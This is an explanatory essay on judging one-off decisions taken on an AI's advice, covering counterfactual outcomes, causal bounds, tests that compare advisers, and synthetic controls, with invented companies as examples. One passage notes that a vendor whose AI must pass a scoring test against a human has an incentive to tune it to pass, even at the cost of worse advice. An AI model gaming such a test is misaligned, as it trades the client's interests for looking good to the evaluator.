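# Counterfactual evaluation of one-off decisions made on an AI's advice

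## One decision, one observed outcome

Counterfactual evaluation means judging a decision by comparing what followed it with what would have followed a different choice. Statisticians, economists and medical researchers developed most of the methods, usually for treatments that many people receive, such as a drug or a training programme. One-off decisions are harder to evaluate. A company that rebuilds its main software or changes whom it sells to does so once, sees one result, and cannot observe what the rejected option would have produced.

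The gap is the same whether the advice came from a consultant, a committee or an AI. But an organisation that takes advice from an AI has to decide how far to rely on it next time, and the most readily available evidence is usually "we did what it recommended and it went well". Judging the advice requires comparing that outcome with what would have happened if the organisation had not followed it.

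### Two invented cases

A payments company runs all its payment software as a single program, so changing the refund page means testing and releasing everything. The head of engineering gives an AI the code, the incident records and the hiring plan, and asks what to do. The AI recommends splitting the program into separate services that exchange messages over a network, each with its own team. Its second choice is to keep the single program and tidy the code. The head of engineering orders the split. Two years later, the company counts the hours in the past year when customers could not pay.

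The other company sells a budgeting app to consumers. Its board asks an AI where to look for growth, and the AI recommends selling the app to employers for their staff instead. The board agrees, and three years later it looks at annual revenue. In both cases, people make the decision and the AI only advises. Both companies and all their figures below are made up.

A is the option the AI recommends, and B is the rejected alternative, the specific option A has to beat. Y is the measure the company will look at later. For the app company, Y(A) is its revenue in three years if it sells to businesses, and Y(B) is its revenue then if it stays with consumers. Both are potential outcomes, the results each option would produce if chosen, whether or not anyone chooses it. Once the board has voted for A, Y(B) becomes a counterfactual outcome, the potential outcome of the option the board did not choose.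 *Statistical modeling* (2020) also distinguishes the two terms by timing, since a counterfactual exists only after the choice.

The individual effect is the difference, Y(A) − Y(B), for one particular company. Most of the literature is about patients, but the textbook chapter *Causality* lists a firm among the units on which an action can have an effect. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* points out that we can ask whether a treatment will help this patient, or whether the switch raised this company's revenue, even though we can't compute a correlation from a single observation.

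Comparing the two outcomes also requires choosing what to measure and on what scale. If outages fall from 60 hours a year to 30, the company can report 30 hours saved or a 50% reduction, and engineers' time might have been a better measure. *Treatment effect* (2026) uses a hypothetical case in which both outcomes are observable to separate this kind of doubt from doubts about counterfactuals, since the company would still have to choose a measure and a scale.

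### The column that stays blank

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gave this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. The table below shows annual revenue, in millions of dollars, for the app company and three similar companies that faced the same choice.

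| Company | Option taken | Y(A), sells to businesses | Y(B), stays with consumers | Y(A) − Y(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app company | A | 12 | | |
| Company 2 | A | 7 | | |
| Company 3 | B | | 9 | |
| Company 4 | B | | 5 | |

Every row has one revenue figure and no effect. Adding a thousand rows would add a thousand revenue figures but leave the effect column empty, which is why *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls the limit logical and not merely statistical. According to *Problem of causal inference*, at least half of the information needed to calculate an individual effect is missing. The share can be more than half because a board that weighed three options sees the outcome of only one.

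Holland stressed the word "observe". He was willing to say that he knew what flicking a light switch does, although he could never observe the same room at the same moment with the switch both flicked and left alone. He knew this from assumptions about rooms and switches that nobody would bother to dispute unless the light began to flicker by itself. He grouped such assumptions into two general solutions, the scientific and the statistical.

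The scientific solution treats moments or units as interchangeable. An experimenter may assume that a device gives the same reading under B at any time (temporal stability) and that exposure to B does not affect later readings (causal transience). The experimenter can then measure the device under B, measure it again under A, and subtract. Or the experimenter may assume that two devices would respond alike (unit homogeneity), and give A to one and B to the other. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing samples that look identical in every relevant respect, but Holland noted that they still cannot prove it.

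Nobody prepares companies that way. The app company cannot sell to businesses for three years and then try consumers under the same conditions, because by then it has a different sales team, less cash and a market that has changed. The payments company could merge its services back into one program, but it would have different engineers and heavier traffic. A company similar enough to stand in for the app company would need the same product, customers and timing, so it would probably be a direct competitor. That would violate another condition in *An introduction to Causal Modelling*, that one unit's treatment must not affect other units' outcomes, because a company that enters the business market takes customers from the companies already there.

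The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on each one. Some units take A and others take B, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is used to estimate the average of the individual effects, which nobody can observe. In the table, the companies that switched average 9.5 million dollars and those that stayed average 7 million, a difference of 2.5 million dollars in favour of switching.

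Suppose we knew the missing outcomes. The app company would have earned 14 by staying and Company 2 would have earned 4, while Company 3 would have earned 10 by switching and Company 4 would have earned 6. The individual effects of switching are then −2, 3, 1 and 1, and their average is 0.75. The observed difference of 2.5 was too large because the two companies that switched were stronger to begin with. They would have averaged 9 by staying, while the companies that did stay averaged 7. Holland called the observed difference the "prima facie" effect to distinguish it from the true average effect.

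Random assignment fixes that problem. If many companies were randomly assigned to switch or not, the observed difference would be close to 0.75. But companies choose their strategies deliberately, which can distort the figures in either direction. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives the example of a sailor who turns the rudder to cancel each gust of wind. The boat goes straight, and an onlooker who sees the rudder move while the course stays the same concludes that the rudder is broken. Similarly, if only the payments companies with the worst programs split them, and they ended up with about as many outages as companies that never needed to, splitting would seem to have no effect.

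The average effect of 0.75 still differs from the effect of −2 in the single case. Holland notes that if effects vary a good deal, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully anyone estimates it. The average carries over to the single case only if the effect is the same for every unit. Researchers can test that assumption in part by estimating the average separately in subgroups, such as small and large companies. If the estimates differ, the assumption is false, but if they agree, it is only plausible. A unique decision also tends to lack the large group of comparable cases that the method requires.

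### Three questions that sound alike

A director who asks whether the AI gave good advice may be asking any of three questions. The first is about realised advantage, meaning whether the chosen option did better than the rejected alternative would have done. The second is about quality at the time of choice, meaning whether the option was the better bet given what the board could have known on the day. The third is about the adviser, meaning whether the company would do better to take its advice from this AI, another one or a consultant. People switch between these questions without noticing, and the answers can conflict.

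Suppose that on the day of the vote, the best available evidence gave selling to businesses an even chance of bringing in 20 million or 12 million dollars a year, and staying with consumers an even chance of 14 million or 10 million. The AI recommended selling to businesses because its average was 16 million, compared with 12 million for consumers. The company followed the advice, and revenue was 12 million. Suppose also that staying with consumers would have brought in 14 million, which we can stipulate because the example is invented. The realised advantage of following the advice is then −2 million, even though the advice was good given the evidence at the time.

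Following a consultant who tells every client to stay put would have gained the board 2 million this time. But across many boards facing the same odds, those that followed the AI would earn on average 4 million a year more than those that followed the consultant. On that evidence, the board should keep the AI, even though following its advice has just lost the board money. If the consultant had made the same recommendation as the AI, the choice of adviser would have made no difference to this decision, whatever the decision's realised advantage.

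Conversely, a poor bet can pay off, and people tend to judge the bet by its payoff, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. Part of the difficulty is that the questions require different evidence. Realised advantage depends on Y(B) for this one company. The documents useful for judging the decision's quality at the time it was made all date from before the vote, and revenue three years later adds little to them. Comparing advisers requires a series of decisions and some way of telling what each adviser would have recommended in them.

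### Better than what

The payments company had at least three options, since it could also have left the program alone. Suppose that doing nothing would have led to 60 hours of outage in the year, tidying the single program to 30, and splitting it to 35. Splitting would then mean 25 fewer hours of outage than doing nothing but 5 more than tidying. A report to the board could truthfully give either comparison. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and he considered this idea the main thing missing from David Hume's account of causation.

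So the company has to name the rejected alternative before it acts. Otherwise, whoever writes the review can pick the comparison afterwards, and it is tempting to compare the result with doing nothing, because leaving the program neglected is usually the easiest option to beat. If the AI's task was to choose between splitting the program and tidying it, doing better than neglect does not show that it chose well.

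The comparison needs a detailed description of the alternative. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* treats potential outcomes as well defined only if each option has a single version, but "split the software" could mean five services or fifty, and "keep one program" could mean a year's work by eight engineers or a promise to do the work later. Unless that alternative has a budget and a schedule, an evaluator may credit the split with an improvement that came from spending money.

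Delegating work to AI makes these problems more pressing. When an AI agent writes the code for the split as well as recommending it, the outage figures reflect both the advice and the quality of the code, and someone has to judge whether the same agent would have done the tidying under B. The engineers who might once have argued for tidying never work out a plan for it, so two years later nobody can describe that option in detail. If rival companies take the same advice from the same model, there are also fewer companies that chose tidying to compare with. The company can partly remedy this with little effort by having the AI record its second choice and a forecast for each option before anyone decides, and keeping the file.

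### Whether anyone needs the counterfactual

Some statisticians think the unobserved outcome is a distraction. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid also argued that counterfactuals are unnecessary for working out the likely effects of an action.

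Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the example of a patient from a group in which 49% recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The doctor should treat, because no other rule that uses the same information would lead to more recoveries among such patients. For this patient, the treatment may cause recovery, prevent it or have no effect. Nobody can find out which, even afterwards, because a treated patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. The recovery rates do put bounds on how often each of these happens. Judea Pearl and colleagues want doctors to look for the patients who would recover only if treated. Dawid and Senn reply that whenever this aim changes the decision, fewer patients recover, which they find hard to call ethical.

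The app company's board was in the same position as the doctor. It had a figure for each option, 16 million and 12 million, and those were enough to vote on. Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, even suggested renaming the field "assisted decision making".

Y(B) may also not exist at all. Dawid used the word "fatalism" for the belief that each unit has potential outcomes that are fixed in advance and that a suitable experiment could uncover. This is hard to believe for the app company, because the result of three more years of selling to consumers would have depended on what rivals did, on people it never hired and on luck. The example uses a single figure of 14 million for convenience. In a real case, a range may be the most anyone can sensibly state, and it is debatable whether even the odds within that range have one correct value.

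Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, set up causal modelling without referring to the outcome of the option not taken. They start with a predictor that forecasts the outcome from a unit's recorded features and an option. They then assume that the average forecast for an option over the future group is within ε of its average over the past data, and within δ of the average outcome that the future group will have if all of it takes that option. If both assumptions hold, the average forecast over the past data is within ε + δ of that average outcome. Anyone can check this, for the options that people go on to take, by waiting for the outcomes. On this view there is no fundamental problem of causal inference, because knowing both outcomes for an old case would not help to predict a new one.

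This works well for fifty payments companies that are about to split their software. Someone forecasts their average outage hours, and two years later the forecast can be checked. If a randomly chosen half agree to tidy their software instead, the forecast for tidying can be checked too. With a single company, only the forecast for the option it took can be checked. Höltgen and Williamson accept this. A model can also predict what would have happened under the other option, but they call such a prediction unverifiable in principle. They still allow it some use as an argument. In their view, for example, the well-known study of the minimum wage in New Jersey and Pennsylvania was not empirical evidence against the standard theory that higher wages reduce employment, but it could give a strong reason to doubt that theory.

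Defenders of counterfactuals mostly answer that people cannot do without them. According to Höltgen and Williamson, Donald Rubin and James Robins did not dispute the conceptual problems in their replies to Dawid and pointed to the framework's usefulness. Pearl (2000) was less conciliatory in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, which begins with the "well-meaning crusades against threats from metaphysics" that statistics has seen. In 2024, Dawid was still working through the differences with Robins and Thomas Richardson in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*.

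The defenders' case is clearest after something has gone wrong. When the payments company has a nine-hour outage, its engineers want to know whether it would have happened in the single program, because the answer affects who gets the blame and what they change. Forecasts for future companies do not answer that. Höltgen and Williamson grant that responsibility seems to involve counterfactuals, and propose to judge people by whether they followed a reasonable policy under reasonable predictions. This seems right for blame, and by that standard the app company's board is not at fault. But it only answers the earlier question of whether the decision was good when it was made. It does not tell the board whether the switch cost the company 2 million dollars, which the board may want to know if it is thinking of switching back.

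Dawid's objection is therefore strongest when the aim is to choose, or to judge a choice by what people knew when they made it. Averages can also be enough to compare advisers. They are not enough to calculate realised advantage, because its definition includes the counterfactual outcome, and any figure for it rests on an assumption that the company cannot test with its own results. Dawid and Senn allow one exception, a fully deterministic system that someone understands completely and can therefore use background knowledge to predict under either option. Small parts of the payments software come close to that. An engineer can feed the recorded request that caused a crash into the old program and see whether it crashes too, but nobody can replay three years of consumer demand for a budgeting app.

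## What results alone can reveal about a decision or an adviser

Suppose the payments company had better evidence than any real company is likely to get. Thousands of similar companies joined a randomised trial in which half split their software and half tidied it. A company succeeded if there were fewer than 40 hours in the year when its customers could not pay. Splitting succeeded for 60% of companies and tidying for 50%, so splitting raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on average and the AI's advice was sound. The payments company split its software and succeeded. Its head of engineering wants to know whether tidying would have failed.

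### What two success rates leave open

The trial cannot settle this, because no company in it did both. Each company belongs to one of four groups, depending on how it would fare under each option. Let x be the share that would succeed only by splitting. Since 60% would succeed by splitting, the share that would succeed either way is 0.6 − x. Subtracting that share from the 50% that would succeed by tidying leaves x − 0.1 that would succeed only by tidying. The remaining 0.5 − x would fail either way.

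| Companies that would | Share | If x = 0.1 | If x = 0.3 | If x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeed only by splitting | x | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| succeed either way | 0.6 − x | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| succeed only by tidying | x − 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| fail either way | 0.5 − x | 40% | 20% | 0% |

None of these shares can be negative, so x must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. For any success rates pA and pB, the probability that A succeeds and B fails is at least max(0, pA − pB) and at most min(pA, 1 − pB). Tian and Pearl (2013) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the trial's results equally well. A larger trial would measure the 60% and 50% success rates more precisely but leave x as uncertain as before. x is 0.3 if a company's success with one option is unrelated to its success with the other, but the trial provides no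 evidence that they are unrelated.

The payments company also knows that it split and succeeded, so it belongs to one of the top two rows, which together make up 60% of companies. The chance that tidying would have failed is therefore x/0.6, which is between 17% and 83%. Even this range assumes that the company's choice was unrelated to its group, as if the trial had assigned it to split. If splitting had failed, the chance that tidying would have succeeded would be (x − 0.1)/0.4, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

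Courts face the same question when someone falls ill after exposure to a chemical. They have often held the defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl explain that this rule is cautious because, if nothing else distorts the comparison, a doubled risk puts the lower bound at 50%. By that standard, the AI could never get credit for the company's success, because tidying already works half the time and no option can succeed more than twice as often.

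### What narrows the range

Knowing more about each company can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the companies in the trial were large and half small. Large companies succeeded 90% of the time by splitting and 50% by tidying, while small ones succeeded 30% and 50% of the time. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but the share that would succeed only by splitting is now between 40% and 50% for large companies and between 0% and 30% for small ones, or between 20% and 40% overall. If the payments company is large, the chance that tidying would have failed, given that splitting succeeded, is between 44% and 56%. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from measurements like these. Dawid and Senn point out that bounds from trial data shrink to a single value only if, within each group, at least one option always succeeds or always fails.

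The value of x can also be fixed by assuming monotonicity, which means that A never does worse than B for anyone, so no company would succeed only by tidying. Then x is exactly 0.1, and the chance that tidying would have failed is 17%. This gives the AI the least possible credit for the success, because if splitting harms no company, it needs to help only 10% of them to produce a 10-point gain.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a test that can refute monotonicity. Under that assumption, the success rate among companies that choose for themselves must lie between the trial's 50% and 60%. If 70% of them succeeded, some must have chosen tidying because it suited them better. A rate of 55% would not prove the assumption. Monotonicity is hard to defend for software anyway, because separate services are exposed to network failures that a single program is not.

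Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use similar assumptions to evaluate AI advisers. Their method suits a hospital that has tested one diagnostic model in a randomised trial, since it can rarely run another trial for every update. They assume that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one would, and that doctors rely more on models that perform better, which helps patients when the model is right and hurts them when it is wrong. With these assumptions and the old trial's data, they bound the average outcome under the new model. In a partly simulated study, the bounds could be tighter than those from an earlier method. The trial's data can refute the assumptions but not confirm them. The method works best when someone later establishes the correct diagnosis for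 every patient, but nobody can later establish whether "split the software" was correct, because that depends on how the alternative would have turned out.

Mueller and Pearl mainly propose combining a trial with records of what happens when people choose for themselves. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose that nobody dies outside the trial, where patients decide for themselves. The patients must somehow be choosing what suits them, so the drug does affect some of them.

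Their fuller example, also invented, uses the recovery rates from the earlier discussion of Dawid and Senn, 49% with the drug and 21% without it, for both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% of both those who take it and those who avoid it recover. Men who take the drug and recover are therefore 49% of all men. The trial showed that only 49% of all men would recover if they all took it, so every man who avoids the drug would have died if he had taken it. Men who avoid the drug and recover are 21% of all men, which matches the recovery rate without the drug, so every man who takes it would have died without it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. Women have the same trial results, but only 27% of the women who take the drug recover, and the same reasoning gives 28% saved and none killed.

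These exact answers depend on very convenient numbers. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, remark that the patients must be "exceptionally adept" at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. With less convenient records, Dawid and Senn could say only that the drug saves between 28% and 40% of patients and kills between 0% and 12%.

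They also doubt that a trial and a set of outside records would ever cover similar enough people, citing an arthritis drug trial whose two parts followed nearly identical plans. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and even those who took the same drug had different results. Companies that let a researcher choose their software design at random would probably differ from other companies at least as much.

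Outside records are also useful only if people choose with some insight into how they would respond. Shu and Li (2026) note in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that the records add nothing if choices are unrelated to each person's response, as in a randomised trial. They prove sharp bounds for any number of options and outcomes, so the payments company could include the option of leaving its program alone, though it would still need the success rates.

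### Whether to choose by these quantities

Mueller and Pearl argue that these quantities should guide decisions too, and consider a case where the drug with equal death rates also relieves pain. A health authority might not care whether the drug is harmless or saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, because the number of deaths is the same, but a patient with mild pain would care a great deal.

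Dawid and Senn answer with the men in the fuller example. A cautious doctor might treat only if the chance of saving a patient is more than three times the chance of killing him. For the men, these chances are 49% and 21%, so the doctor would treat none of them. Without treatment 21% would recover, compared with 49% with it.

Sarvet and Stensrud found that much of this disagreement disappears once both sides use the same information. The outside records show what each man would have chosen. Among men who would avoid the drug, it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, and among men who would take it, it lowers the rate by 70 points. A doctor who asks each man his preference and follows it would see 70% recover. Working this out doesn't require counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud proved that, when the two kinds of data can be combined, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly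 when an ordinary comparison within these groups does. The payments company could do something similar by recording which option its engineers favoured before they saw the AI's advice, since the engineers may know things that are not in the files.

The dispute is also about whether such preferences make sense at all. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a player gives the 1/6 game full credit if they would survive it but die in the 1/7 game, and gives the 1/7 game only half credit in the reverse case. If the games are independent, the 1/6 game earns 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, and the 1/7 game earns half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, so the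 player chooses the 1/6 game even though it is more dangerous.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a courtroom, where a judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, and bail slightly lowers the chance of another arrest. A judge who thinks causing harm by intervening is worse than failing to prevent it may reasonably choose release. Likewise, some boards would probably regret a loss from following an AI's advice more than an equal loss from ignoring it. Koch and colleagues proved that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they rank combinations of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur.

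A coherent preference may still be impossible to apply. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that data can reveal which policy such a preference favours only if the preference is additive, meaning that it scores each potential outcome separately and sums the scores. This result assumes that choices in the data are as good as random once one accounts for recorded features. With two options, every additive preference ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary preference that depends only on the chosen option and its outcome. The company could therefore reach any choice between splitting and tidying that the data can support without using counterfactuals. With three or more options, the rankings can differ.

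Dawid and Senn's approach is enough to choose between two options, but the bounds are still the best answer to the head of engineering's question.

### A record that fits two opposite stories

Companies rarely know how often their strategies succeed. They are more likely to have a record of past decisions and of who recommended what. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outsider can use such a record to tell which of two parties knows more.

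In each period, a decision-maker and an adviser each pick an option, but an outsider sees only the result of the decision-maker's pick. One party is strictly better informed, meaning it knows everything the other knows and something more that would improve its choices, but the outsider does not know which party this is. Babichenko has governments and oppositions in mind, since nobody finds out how the opposition's proposals would have worked. In a company that always follows its AI, the AI is in effect the decision-maker, and the head of engineering it overrules is the adviser.

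Babichenko's example has a safe option that is always worth 2 and a risky option that is worth 1 or 3. The risky option is worth more on average if the chance of a 3 is above 50%. We assume for now that both parties honestly pick what they think is best. The table gives each party's estimate of the chance of a 3 in two opposite situations.

| Share of cases | Decision-maker takes | Adviser recommends | Estimates if the adviser knows more | Estimates if the decision-maker knows more | Result on record |
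|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | safe | safe | decision-maker 40%, adviser 0% | both 40% | 2 |
| 1/3 | safe | risky | decision-maker 40%, adviser 80% | decision-maker 40%, adviser 60% | 2 |
| 1/3 | risky | risky | both 80% | decision-maker 80%, adviser 60% | 3 in four cases out of five, otherwise 1 |

If the adviser knows more, the decision-maker cannot tell the cases in the top row from those in the middle row, so it estimates 40% for both (the average of 0% and 80%) and chooses the safe option. If the decision-maker knows more, the adviser cannot tell the cases in the middle row from those in the bottom row, so it estimates 60% for both (the average of 40% and 80%) and recommends the risky option.

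The outsider sees the same record whether the adviser or the decision-maker knows more. Out of every 15 cases, the parties agree on the safe option in 5 and disagree in 5, with a result of 2 each time. In the other 5 they agree on the risky option, which results in 3 four times and 1 once. The average result is 2.2. If the adviser knows more, following its advice would have raised the average to 2.4. If the decision-maker knows more, following the advice would have lowered it to about 2.13. The difference comes entirely from the 5 disagreements, where nobody tried the risky option. Even a million more cases would not show the outsider who knows more, because they would come in the same proportions.

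The example also shows that a good record proves little. An AI whose advice the company always takes could average 2.2 for years even if the head of engineering's rejected proposals would have done better.

### When both parties want to pass the test

Babichenko then drops the assumption of honesty and supposes that both parties care only about being selected. They know how the outsider will judge them and choose accordingly. The outsider uses a scoring test, which gives each period a number based on the decision, the advice and the result, and selects a party by the average. Babichenko proves three main theorems about such tests.

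If the two parties choose simultaneously, a scoring test identifies the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker's score rises by the value of the result if both parties picked the same option, and falls by that value if they didn't. The outsider selects the decision-maker if the average score is zero or more, and otherwise the adviser. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, while the adviser tries to prevent a match.

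The test works because the decision-maker has to randomise, and the right odds depend on what the options are worth. Suppose both parties know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. If the decision-maker always took the option worth 9, the adviser would always recommend the other one, and the decision-maker would lose 9 points. To avoid this, the decision-maker should take the more valuable option only one time in ten. A decision-maker who knows less than the adviser will sometimes get the odds wrong, and the adviser can exploit the mistake.

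The outsider can learn more from parties who are playing to win than from honest ones, because a decision-maker who randomises takes every option some of the time. The record therefore includes results that honest choices would never have produced.

Getting this information greatly reduces what the decision-maker earns. Taking the 9 one time in ten earns 1.8 on average instead of 9. The second theorem is that every scoring test has this kind of problem. With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could achieve by simply choosing well, and a coin toss already achieves half. The theorem assumes that the parties want only to pass, and it holds even if they face the same situation every time.

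Companies usually see an AI's recommendation before they decide, so the third theorem applies. If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in general, whoever goes first. Under any test that might have worked, the party that goes second can guarantee itself an average score of zero while knowing nothing about the options. Awarding ties to the party that goes first does not help, because the score would then have to reflect the results of both options, and the outsider sees only one.

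Companies that can accept or reject each of a series of risky projects are an exception, if rejecting has a fixed, known value. When the adviser speaks first, a scoring test can identify the better-informed party. The test counts only accepted projects, and the decision-maker gains points if the adviser's recommendation turns out wrong and loses points if it turns out right. But a well-informed decision-maker who wants to pass will accept a bad project because the adviser recommended it, and reject a good one that would make the adviser look right. When the decision-maker goes first, this test is unavailable, because an adviser who knows that a rejected project was good can't prove it.

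The same problem could arise with an AI. If the payments company renews its AI contract only when the AI passes a test of this kind against the head of engineering, the vendor has a reason to tune the AI to pass, and the tuned AI may give worse advice than it otherwise could. Babichenko's assumption that the parties care only about the test result is extreme, since a vendor also wants its customers to do well. The theorems therefore show the direction of the vendor's incentive more reliably than its strength.

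Tests that treat periods differently can avoid the trade-off in the long run. With simultaneous choices, the outsider can apply the scoring test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward the decision-maker for good results in all the others. The tests become so rare that the loss they cause, averaged over all periods, shrinks to zero. The outsider can still make the probability of selecting the right party as close to 1 as desired, though the first hundred decisions would include only ten tests.

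### Forecasts, and the single decision

Babichenko's solution is to ask both parties for a forecast as well as a choice. Each forecasts the result of the action taken, and the outsider selects the party with the smaller average squared error. An adviser who does not yet know what the decision-maker will do gives a forecast for each option, and only the one for the chosen option counts. Squared error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they minimise it on average by stating the true expected result. The outsider can also leave a small chance that the selection depends on results, so that the decision-maker still has a reason to choose well. In the payments company, the AI and the head of engineering would both forecast the hours of outage after a split and after tidying. Once the company had chosen the split, only their forecasts for splitting would count.

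Anyone can check the forecasts against what happened, which isn't possible with claims about rejected options. Babichenko notes that astute politicians often prefer to talk about consequences that nobody will observe. Earlier research that Babichenko reviews found that an uninformed expert could pass tests designed for a single forecaster, but comparing two experts can show which one knows more.

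Babichenko outlines the remedy without a formal proof, and expects the better-informed party to win. The example with the safe and risky options suggests that the better-informed party may only tie. If the adviser knows more, its extra knowledge is all about cases in which the decision-maker plays safe. When the decision-maker takes the risk, both parties forecast 2.6 and tie. If the decision-maker knows more, an adviser that relies on its own 60% estimate will forecast 2.2 and lose. But an adviser that realises the decision-maker takes the risk only when the chance is 80% will also forecast 2.6 and tie. The scores reflect only knowledge about the chosen option, so they can miss a party's better knowledge of the other one.

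None of these tests can show who was right about a single decision. They compare averages over a long series, and even then they show only who is better informed. Babichenko's proof for finite records can require 160,000 decisions if a better-informed adviser gains only 0.1 points per decision. For one choice between two options, the matching score is positive if the parties agreed and negative if they disagreed, whatever the result, so the outsider would select the decision-maker after any agreement and the adviser after any disagreement.

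A single forecast provides a little more information. If the AI predicted 33 hours of outage after the split, the head of engineering predicted 45 and the company recorded 35, the AI was closer, but one bad night could have reversed that. Even a perfect forecast of 35 hours would not show whether tidying instead would have led to 30 hours or 60.

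## Synthetic controls and other comparisons with similar organisations

A company can estimate what would have happened under the option it rejected by looking at organisations that chose differently. Researchers have long made such comparisons by picking one or two units that seem similar, such as Pennsylvania in the study of New Jersey's minimum wage. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) objected that researchers often judge this similarity subjectively. They further developed the synthetic control method, which Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal had introduced in 2003. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several comparison units. A fixed procedure chooses the weights so that the average matches the past of the unit that made the decision.

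### Building the comparison

Using new figures, suppose the app company had revenue of $10 million in the year its board voted to sell to employers, and $15 million three years later. An analyst wants to know what its revenue would have been if it had kept selling to consumers.

The analyst starts with a donor pool, the units that did not take the decision. Here, these are two other budgeting apps that kept selling to consumers, with revenue of 8 million and 12 million in the year of the vote. The analyst then finds non-negative weights that add up to one and make the donors' weighted average revenue match the company's. Equal weights do this, since half of 8 plus half of 12 is 10, the company's revenue in million that year. The same weights are then applied to the donors' later revenue. Three years after the vote, the two apps have revenue of 11 million and 13 million, so the synthetic control's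 revenue is 12 million. The company's revenue is 15 million, so the estimated effect of switching is 3 million.

With J donors, the estimate for year t is

R(t) − [w1·R1(t) + w2·R2(t) + … + wJ·RJ(t)],

where R(t) is the company's revenue, R1(t) to RJ(t) are the donors' revenues and w1 to wJ are the weights. A real study has to match several years of revenue and other features, such as price and number of users. For each feature, the procedure squares the difference between the company and the weighted average of the donors, multiplies it by the feature's importance, and looks for the weights that make the total smallest. Analysts often set the importances so that the synthetic control tracks past revenue as closely as possible.

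Because no weight is negative, the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest donor, whereas a regression estimate can fall outside that range. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the difference with a study of how German reunification affected West Germany's economy. An ordinary regression gave four countries negative weights, while the synthetic control was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. People who know those economies can look at these weights and dispute them.

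Because of this limit, some companies also have no synthetic control. If the app company had started at 20 million, no average of 8 million and 12 million could have matched it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor. The analyst could compare growth rates instead of revenue, but Abadie warns that this can make the data noisier.

### What the comparison assumes

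The argument for the method uses a model in which organisations rise and fall together because a few influences affect them all. For example, the revenue of every budgeting app might depend on interest rates and the price of advertising, with each app having its own sensitivity to them. Nobody observes these sensitivities, but if a weighted average of donors follows the company's revenue through many years of rises and falls, the average's sensitivities are probably about the same as the company's. Abadie and colleagues proved that in a model like this, when the match is close, the possible bias shrinks as the record of the past gets longer. The possible bias grows with the size of chance shocks, and it can also grow with the number of donors, because a larger pool makes it easier to match the past by luck.

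The example above used one year of history, which is far too little. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) shows why with a case in which the treated unit's outcome averages 1, every donor's averages 0, and all the outcomes vary by chance. With enough donors, some weighted average will match the treated unit's single past result exactly, but it will consist of donors that happened to have a good year. In later years the synthetic control falls back to 0 on average, so the estimated effect is too high by 1 on average. In the example above, if the donor with revenue of 12 million usually earns 8 million and had won one large contract that year, then 2 of the 3 million might be a difference that existed before the vote.

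The relation between the company and its donors also has to stay the same after the decision. Koo and Guo (2026), in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, distinguish two problems. The relation may change, for instance if a new privacy law hurts some apps more than others, or the past data may fit more than one set of weights equally well. Suppose a third donor had revenue of 10 million in the year of the vote and 14 million three years later. Giving it all the weight matches the company's past just as well as splitting the weight equally between the other two, but the gap is then 1 million instead of 3 million. Mixtures of the two sets of weights give every figure in between. Koo and Guo propose reporting the value closest to zero in such a range, here 1 million. If the true weights are among those considered, this figure has the right sign and does not exaggerate the effect.

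Spillovers distort the gap too. When the app company stops pursuing consumers, some of its users will move to the donors. If that added 1 million to each donor's revenue, the synthetic control would have been 11 million without the spillover, and the true effect would be 4 million. The analyst can drop the closest rivals from the pool, but those are often the apps whose response to the market is most like the company's.

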